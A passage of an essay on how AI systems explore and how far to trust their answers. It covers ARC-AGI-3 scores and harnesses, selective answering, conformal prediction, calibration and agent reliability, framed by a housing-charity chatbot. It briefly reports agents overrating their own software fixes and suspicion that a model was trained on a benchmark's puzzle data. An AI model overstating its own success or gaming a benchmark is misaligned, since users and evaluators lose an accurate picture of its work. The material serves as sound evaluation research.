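GPT-4 was nearly as good as the children at associations but 9 points behind them at finding a new use for a familiar object. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 found the useful object only 9 per cent of the time.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik also discuss experiments on new causal structures. Children played with an on-screen machine that lit up when they put the right objects on it. Sometimes one object was enough, and sometimes it took two together. Children who tried different combinations could usually work out the rule, while language models given the problem in writing struggled.

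These findings are about models from 2023 and earlier, and they provide only indirect evidence about exploration. Nobody in the tool experiment could try the teapot, and the language models had no machine to play with. The results suggest that children are good at learning by acting, but a fair test of a model has to let it act too.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games released in March 2026, lets people and AI systems explore under similar conditions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, describes how a game works:

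1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours.
2. The player takes one action. Depending on the game, this means pressing one of up to five keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move.
3. The grid changes only in response to the player's actions, and the player can think for as long as it likes between them.
4. When the player reaches the goal of a level, the next and usually harder level begins.

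Nobody tells the player the rules, what the keys do or what the goal is. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, but random play should almost never complete a later level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

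Systems get a higher score for using fewer actions. If a typical successful human player completes a level in h actions and the system takes a actions, the system's score for the level is (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for beating the human baseline. A system that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 therefore scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the second and never completes the third. Its score for the game is

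(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 10 per cent.

The score counts actions equally whether they are spent finding out the rules or using them, so it rewards exploration only when it saves actions later. A system that already knew a game would get the best score without exploring, which is why the official scores come from games that the Foundation keeps private.

Keeping the test games private does not stop developers from training models on similar ones. On the Foundation's earlier puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number-to-colour code, although its instructions did not mention it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a sign that the model's training included a lot of data from those puzzles. Developers have had public examples of the new games since March, and could have trained models on large numbers of imitations. To limit the benefit of such training, the designers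 made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules.

### Scores during 2026

At launch, the best result was 0.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2 per cent.

OpenAI thought its model's low score came partly from the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness deleted the oldest of these once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company let it keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. OpenAI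 estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and shortens long conversations. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

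ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November, lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, but does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, including lower scores for three of the leading models with the Standard harness. The higher figures in *Results* therefore appear to come from the Provider Adapter.

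| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness and lower with the Provider Adapter. Many other models released in the autumn still do badly. In *Results*, Grok 4.7 scores 10.1 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.8, so a recent model does not necessarily explore well.

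### How GPT-6 Astra played

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and invented a shorthand for them. One note recorded the lengths of several moving parts and the order in which to extend and retract them. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

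Astra was therefore testing its own picture of the game by acting, which Pezzulo and colleagues say passive AI can't do. This is also better evidence of understanding than the orbit model gave, because Astra wrote down rules and used them to plan.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Astra had no instruction to save actions, because ARC Prize doesn't tell the models how it scores them.

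The human baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. The players were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and experienced puzzle solvers might have needed fewer actions.

Counting actions also leaves out the money spent on thinking. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. A person might press a key to see what it does, while Astra can consider many possible rules before it presses anything. Thinking first is an advantage when actions are dangerous or expensive, as in surgery, but it matters less when the system can try things freely.

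### Whether the model or the harness explores

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This is higher than its best score with the Standard harness at any effort.

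The title of TNW's article goes too far, however. GPT-5.6 Sol also kept its reasoning and used summaries in OpenAI's own test, but it scored only 38.3 per cent, even though it played the easier public games. The harness can't explain why Astra did so much better under similar conditions. Astra's score depended on both the model and the harness.

The systems reply to the Chinese room likewise attributes understanding to the whole system, including the man's scratch paper. The Provider Adapter resembles the scratch paper because it keeps what the model has already worked out and adds no knowledge of the games. If we took away a chemist's notebook after every experiment, she might repeat experiments and lose track of her theory, but we would not conclude that the notebook had been doing the chemistry. By this reasoning, the model does the exploring, but it needs a memory to do it well.

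Other harnesses contribute more, so some of the skill in exploring belongs to the people who designed them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, which requires a model to write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against what has happened and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99 per cent on the public games, without any change to their weights. The method ran Fable 5 on any game where Opus 4.8 had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Retrodict, a harness listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires a model to show, before it takes another action, that its proposed rules fit everything it has seen.

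That skill may not carry over to other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an early test of a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

Chollet uses a similar distinction to decide which harness settings are fair. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he accepts general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that companies may then use different settings, but considers this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

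A company whose software discards Astra's reasoning after each step is using a system closer to the one that scored 62.7 per cent than to the one that scored 99.9 per cent.

### What the games leave out

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 is deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If a key moves a block once, the player can count on it to do so again. In medicine, a drug may help one patient and harm the next, and a patient who recovers might have done so anyway, so testing the drug requires many patients and a comparison group. A system could be excellent at the games and still draw conclusions about medicines from a single case.

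The games are also closed, in that everything that affects the result is in the program. Each level has a definite goal, and the next level appears when the player reaches it. A person who wants to know why sales have fallen gets no such signal of success, and the cause may be something that nobody has recorded. Some games also let the player undo a move, which isn't possible with many real actions. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it does not consider a perfect score proof of human-level general intelligence.

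In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, and he sees Astra's notes as support for that view. But he says the key question is still how robust this ability is, and he predicts many problems with open-ended tasks, though he offers no test results for that prediction.

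Another limitation is that the models' weights stay fixed while they play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that keeps what it learns about each game only in the text it is processing and its own files, so it would lose that knowledge if both were deleted. The system tries a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs. It ran on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition.

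A system that forgets what it learned about a game may still have understood the game while playing it. A person who learns a card game and later forgets the rules still understood it when they played. But forgetting matters to anyone who uses a system for months, because the system may have to investigate the same problem every time unless the harness saves what it learns and supplies it later.

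A model whose weights are fixed during play may still have learned actively during training. One of Frieder's versions used weights from reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success, so the model had learned partly from the results of its actions. *Generating meaning* treats this kind of learning as the main difference between living things and generative AI.

### Exploring when told to and exploring by choice

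Before each game, the ARC Prize Foundation tells the model, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what winning involves, but it does not decide that winning matters or that the game is worth investigating. A person in a waiting room may pick up a strange puzzle just to see how it works, as the animal pressed lever B even though it already had a reliable source of apple. ARC-AGI-3 can't detect this kind of curiosity and would penalise it, because pressing a key unrelated to the goal uses up an action.

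An examiner could test whether a system explores unprompted by giving it 200 actions in a new game, without setting a goal, and then asking how the game works. A second copy that had only seen a recording of 200 random actions would answer the same questions. If the first copy gave better answers, it would have chosen informative actions without needing a goal. The examiner would have to avoid telling the system to explore, and even inviting it to try the game might be a hint.

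Understanding probably does not require curiosity of this kind. A mechanic who investigates only the cars that customers bring in can understand engines very well. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that the mechanic's understanding grew out of years of childhood play. That may explain how people come to understand things, but it does not show that every system must develop understanding in the same way.

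The second premise is more plausible if it requires a system to look for missing information when a question depends on it. The best systems of late 2026 do this in ARC-AGI-3, so the third premise is false if it means that no current model looks for missing information. But the evidence comes from games in which it is clear from the start that the model has been told almost nothing. Outside such games, a system may have to detect that something is missing before it has any reason to look.

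### Asking for missing information

Asking the user a question is the simplest form of exploration for a chatbot. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) tested this ability in *QuestBench*. They took problems in school mathematics, logic and planning, and left out one fact that the solution required. In a planning problem, for example, a robot might have to move a block, but the description leaves out whether another block is on top of it. The model was given a list of questions and had to choose the one that would supply the missing fact.

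Leading models of the time did very well on school mathematics, but chose the right question to ask only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. They struggled even with problems they could solve when given all the facts. Solving a complete problem is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell what an incomplete one lacks.

These models were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may do better. The list of questions in the test also made the task easier, because it gave the model a reason to think about what was missing. In ordinary use, a tenant might ask how much notice she must give her landlord without saying where she lives. Her message doesn't prompt the system to ask for her location, and the system can easily give a confident answer for the wrong country.

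An examiner can test a system on such cases with paired questions, one missing a fact needed for the answer and one including it, as Şenol and colleagues did with their documents. A good system asks for the fact when it is missing and answers directly when it is there.

Active inference offers a way to judge whether a question was worth asking. Suppose the tenant could live in either of two places with different rules. If they are equally likely, her answer provides one bit of information. If 95 per cent of the system's users live in one of them, her answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average, and the system might reasonably state its assumption and answer. But the value of asking also depends on preferences, so if giving too little notice would cost her a month's rent, the system should ask where she lives even though it could probably guess.

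## Deciding how far to trust an answer to a new kind of question

Suppose a housing charity lets tenants ask a chatbot about notice, deposits and repairs. Before the launch, staff asked it 300 such questions, and every answer was right. Most tenants now ask similar questions, but a few ask about things the staff never tested, such as a law that took effect last month or the rules for renting a houseboat. The charity has to decide how far to trust the chatbot's answers to these questions.

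### What a perfect test record shows

If a system gets a share p of questions wrong, its chance of answering n questions without a mistake is (1 – p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 questions, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance is even lower at higher error rates, so if the system answers all 300 questions correctly, the charity can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The exact limit after n correct answers is 1 – 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. For large n, it is about 3/n.

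This limit applies only to questions drawn the same way as the 300. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population that nobody has seen in full. The charity used the questions its staff happened to think of, and if none was about houseboats, the perfect record puts no limit on the error rate for questions about them.

Related questions also weaken the evidence. If the staff asked ten questions about each of 30 leases, and the chatbot tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent questions would. The limit would then be nearly 10 per cent.

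The charity could instead draw 300 questions at random from what tenants actually ask. If 5 per cent of those are of new kinds, the sample will contain about 15 of them. Even if the system answered all 15 correctly, the charity could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate on new kinds is below about 18 per cent. Unless the random sample is very large, it will contain too few new kinds of question to estimate that rate precisely, so the charity should also collect extra questions of those kinds and report the results separately.

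### An error budget

Suppose the chatbot gets 1 per cent of familiar questions and 40 per cent of new kinds wrong. If familiar questions make up 95 per cent of use, the overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 0.95% + 2% = 2.95%.

New kinds of question make up only one in 20 but account for about two-thirds of the errors. To reduce those errors, the charity could find a system that withholds four in five of its wrong answers on new kinds, so that tenants see wrong answers to only 8 per cent of them, or a more accurate system that gets only 12 per cent of them wrong. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, and the last column assumes that new kinds have grown to half of all questions.

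| System | New kinds are 5% of use | New kinds are 50% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.95% | 20.5% |
| Withholds four in five wrong answers on new kinds | 1.35% | 4.5% |
| Gets only 12% of new kinds wrong | 1.55% | 6.5% |
| Does both | 1.07% | 1.7% |

The original system's error rate rises from 2.95 to 20.5 per cent even though the system has not changed. A new housing law could cause such a rise in a month.

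A system's competence and its knowledge of its own gaps both make the charity's service more reliable, but they are not equally useful to tenants. Out of 100 questions of new kinds, the system that withholds answers gives 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and leaves 32 questions unanswered. The more competent system gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The first is the better choice only if leaving a tenant without an answer does less than an eighth as much harm as giving a wrong one. That may be true if the tenant can phone an adviser the same day. The comparison favours the first system by assuming that it never withholds a right answer.

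### Selective answering

To avoid giving wrong answers, a system needs a rule for deciding which answers to withhold. In selective answering, it gives an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

The charity might choose a confidence threshold by trying several on 1,000 familiar questions. At a threshold of 0.9, the chatbot might answer 900 and get two wrong, a risk of 0.2 per cent. But if it is almost as confident about new kinds of question, the same threshold might let it answer 800 out of 1,000 of those and get 280 wrong, a risk of 35 per cent.

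Kamath, Jia and Liang measured this problem with BERT in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained it to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mixture in which half the questions came from a different source, such as news articles or trivia. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether each of BERT's answers was right, using the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80 or 90 per cent of its answers right.

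| Basis for deciding when to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Classifier trained on familiar questions | 54% | 27% |
| Classifier trained on familiar and some unfamiliar questions | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect choice of which answers to withhold | 75% | 67% |

Training the classifier on unfamiliar questions helped, even though they came from a different source from those in the test. The charity could therefore benefit from trying its threshold on some unusual questions, even if it can't predict which ones tenants will ask. However, the gain was small, and every method fell far short of a perfect choice. The thresholds were also chosen on the test itself to give the stated accuracy. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023), which is about questions on pictures, warns that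 a threshold set for a certain risk on one set of questions does not give the same risk on a different set.

Some models never use the option to withhold an answer. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), Qwen3 answered every question, however difficult, although its instructions allowed it to skip. An instruction such as "say so if you are not sure" therefore can't be relied on until someone has tested it.

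### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe the standard method. With 99 reference questions and a target of 90 per cent, it works like this:

1. Staff collect 99 questions with known answers.
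2. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A high score means that the model found the right answer unlikely.
3. They put the scores in order and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a tenant's question, they keep every answer whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives "one month" a probability of 0.70, "two months" 0.20 and "four weeks" 0.10, the set contains "one month" and "two months". The tenant can tell from a larger set that the model is less certain.

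The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If the tenant's question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the right answer. This assumes that the 100 questions were equally likely to arrive in any order, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A question about last month's law breaks the assumption if all the reference questions are older than the law.

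The guarantee can also hide failures even when the assumption is true, because it is an average over all questions. Suppose the charity sets a target of 95 per cent. Familiar questions make up 95 per cent of use, so the guarantee would hold even if the sets contained the right answer to every familiar question and to none of the new kinds. If new kinds then grew to half of use, only half the sets would contain the right answer.

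Lin and colleagues tested the effect of changing the subject. They took multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, used one subject for reference and another for the test, and tried all 272 ordered pairs with 16 open models. Every model fell well below the 90 per cent target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

They also developed a partial fix, which gives more weight to reference questions that resemble the new ones. It raised coverage most where the standard method had failed worst, but made the sets somewhat larger. It also needs a batch of the new questions in advance, though not their answers, and it works poorly if the model behaves very differently on questions that look alike, as one about a houseboat and one about a flat may.

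The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only settings such as the randomness of word choice or the numerical precision of the weights. Across eight models and 12 combinations of settings, they found that tests with matching settings can greatly overstate how often the sets contain the right answer in use. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the model saw several other AI agents all agree on wrong answers. Coverage fell from 90 to 74 per cent overall, but from 87 to 47 per cent on questions where the model had low confidence, so a company that monitored only the average would miss the larger drop.

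### Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

Thresholds and prediction sets would both work better on new kinds of question if models became less confident whenever they became less accurate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and got 79 per cent of answers right.

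One of their tests, LifeEval, changes only the difficulty of a question. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person reached, and guesses the age at death. It then estimates the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US life tables.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
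|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |

The models were underconfident on the easiest questions and badly overconfident on the hardest, as people often are. Their confidence fell by only 46 points when the true probability fell by 82. Models trained to reason did much better. On LifeEval as a whole, their average confidence was within a point of their average accuracy, while the other models were about 14 points too confident.

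However, the better results for reasoning models may not carry over to new questions whose difficulty is hidden. A margin of one year is obviously harder than a margin of 20, so the model has a clear reason to lower its confidence. But a question about a new housing law may not look difficult. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Other researchers have tested confidence estimates on questions in a new subject or language. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way of training models to state their confidence both before and after they reason. Training only on mathematics also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though the models were still not well calibrated on them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from whether a model's repeated answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, its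 calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities. But one version of the method, which had done well on familiar questions, did worse than the token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. The best-calibrated system on a familiar test may therefore not be the best-calibrated one on new kinds of question.

### AI agents that misjudge their own work

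The charity might later want an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, to fill in and send a tenant's forms. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent tried 165 tasks that required web searches and work with files, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data.

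One of their measures is whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p – 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, while four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy.

Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, though accuracy rose a lot. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but on the web and file tasks recent agents were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, so the better calibration did not make it easier to decide which results to check.

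These findings don't show that newer agents fail as often as older ones. If an agent goes from 50 to 80 per cent accuracy, its users see far fewer failures even if its consistency stays the same. The tests can also mislead. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained. The agents looked better calibrated on the corrected set, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge.

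In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents try to fix 100 problems in real software. Another copy of the same model then read each fix and estimated the chance that it worked. This reviewer could explore the code but could not see the results of the tests used to decide whether the fix worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that worked |
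|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates of the chance that a fix would work. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small change an 85 per cent chance of working. A reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the result and gave the change 25 per cent, and it did fail. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad fixes by about the same amount, so it made the reviewer more cautious but no better at finding faults. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad fixes, though with only 100 problems the difference could be chance.

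Agreement between models was no safer to rely on. Before any work began, the three models agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

An agent's internal activity may give a better warning of failure than signals from its output. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that internal activity was the better predictor of success on programming and database tasks, but they tested only three fairly small models.

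### Checks from outside the model

An outside check doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own answer. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, running the tests settled what the reviewers had misjudged. Different checks miss different mistakes:

| Check | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the ones before | The formal statement may not be what the user meant |
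| Running code | The program works on the inputs tried | Faults on other inputs, or a security flaw |
| Retrieval of a source | A document supports the answer | The document may be out of date or apply elsewhere |
| Human reviewer | Whatever the reviewer knows or can find out | Plausible mistakes, especially when the reviewer is in a hurry |

In mathematics, a proof checker can make the model's track record almost irrelevant, but the charity has no check as good. Its harness can retrieve the current law and show the passage to the tenant, but the passage may not cover houseboats, and the model may misread it.

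It can also ask its advisers to review answers. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 questions a week and an adviser catches four in five wrong answers. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cut the error rate from 2.95 to 0.59 per cent. Reviewing only the 50 answers to new kinds of question would cut it to 1.35 per cent, the same rate as if the chatbot withheld four in five of its wrong answers to those questions. This saves work only if a person or software can recognise which questions are new. If new kinds grew to half of all questions, advisers would have to review 500 answers a week, and the error rate would still be 4.5 per cent.

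A reviewer helps only if they have time to step in. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The charity could let the agent draft a tenant's notice for a reviewer to check long before it lets the agent send one by itself.

Some answers cannot be checked independently when the user needs them. A tenant may ask whether she would win a dispute that no court has yet decided, or whether her landlord will sell the building next year. Advisers can comment on the reasoning, but only events will show whether the answer was right. The charity could compare the chatbot's earlier predictions with what happened, but that track record would have the same limits as the one from the 300 questions.

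### Whether a verdict on understanding adds anything

Suppose two chatbots each answer the charity's 300 questions perfectly, and an expert says that only one of them understands housing law. If the expert has seen only those answers, the verdict adds no evidence. If the charity trusted that chatbot more because of the verdict, it would be counting the test results twice.

A verdict can still be useful if it organises a system's record in a way that helps people predict which questions the system will get wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 language models and 63 tasks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or attention to what other people believe. A language model then rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to 5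 or more. If a system has handled logical demands only up to level 2, it will probably fail a question that demands level 4 logical reasoning, however well it does on everything else.

They then trained a simple program to use these ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. For comparison, a second program used only the words in the question. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

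| Questions to predict | From demands | From wording |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| New sets of tests | 0.75 | 0.48 |

A model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives the same prediction for every question. Similarity of wording predicted results almost as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but was useless on new sets of tests. The ratings kept much of their value there because they describe what a question requires. They do not come from anything inside the model, so predictions based on them still summarize its answers, but they are far more useful than the average score. An AUROC of 0.75 still leaves many failures unpredicted.

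The expert might also have evidence that the answers don't contain. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing how a model solves a task helps to predict its mistakes. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had found the internal activity that Llama 3 8B uses for this comparison. They copied that activity from a new question into questions the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the model was using the method already identified. If it did not, they predicted that the model would get the new question wrong.

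When researchers replaced the dollar sign with the lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent. Checking the model's internal method predicted its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 at best for the model's confidence. In another task, the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. When the language was changed, the AUROC was 0.997 for the check and 0.77 for confidence. The check was the best predictor in eight of the ten altered conditions.

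This is the best evidence that a finding about understanding can add to a track record, but it has limits. Most of the changes, such as typing errors and rewording, didn't alter the right answer, so these were not fully new kinds of question. Someone also has to know the model's method first, and nobody has a complete description of how a leading chatbot answers questions about housing law. On a broad exam where researchers knew only part of the method, the check did slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions and only slightly better when a distracting remark was added.

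The word "understands" is therefore a poor guide by itself. The charity should ask the expert which principles the chatbot applies, what evidence supports this, and where it stops applying them correctly. If the expert says that the chatbot works out notice periods from the date and type of the tenancy but ignores which country the property is in, the charity knows which questions to send to an adviser.

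### A procedure for the decision

Someone who has to rely on a particular system can take these steps in order:

1. Decide what a wrong answer would cost, and what it would cost to have no answer. If a mistake would be cheap and easy to undo, it may be enough to try the answer and see.
2. Compare the question with those in the system's tests. Look for a difference that could change the answer, such as a new law, a different country or an unusual kind of property. If there is none, use the error rate from the tests.
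3. If there is such a difference, look for an outside check, and use it before acting on the answer.
4. If no check is good enough, collect questions of the new kind with known answers, and ask them with the same model, settings and harness. Thirty right answers out of 30 put the error rate below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even a few wrong answers may be enough to rule the system out.
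5. Look at the system's confidence on those questions. Use it to decide which answers to accept only if the wrong ones clearly have lower confidence than the right ones.
6. If there is neither a check nor a test, treat the answer as a suggestion. Ask a person who knows the subject, or choose a step that can be reversed.
7. Keep a record of how the answers turn out and of how many questions are of new kinds. Repeat the tests when that share grows, or when the supplier changes the model or its settings.
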